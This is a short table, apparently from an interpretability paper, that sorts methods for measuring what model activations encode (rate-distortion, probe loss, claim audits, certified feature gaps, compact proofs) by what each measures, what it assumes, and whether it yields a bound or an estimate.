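| Rate-distortion | bits needed for a given FVE | a known distribution of activations | bound |
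| Fano's inequality | a reader's accuracy | a limit on the information, and equally likely answers | bound |
| Probe's loss on fresh data | least information in the activation | fresh data from the same source | bound, apart from sampling error |
| Claim audit | share of claims that are right | reliable judging and similar future texts | estimate |
| CHIVE | help in predicting behavior | similar behaviors and a capable predictor | estimate |
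| Intervention | effect of a direction | similar prompts and a change of reasonable size | estimate |
| Certified feature gap | largest error near a sentence | one layer and a chosen region | bound |
| Compact proof | a model's accuracy | a mathematical definition of the task | bound |
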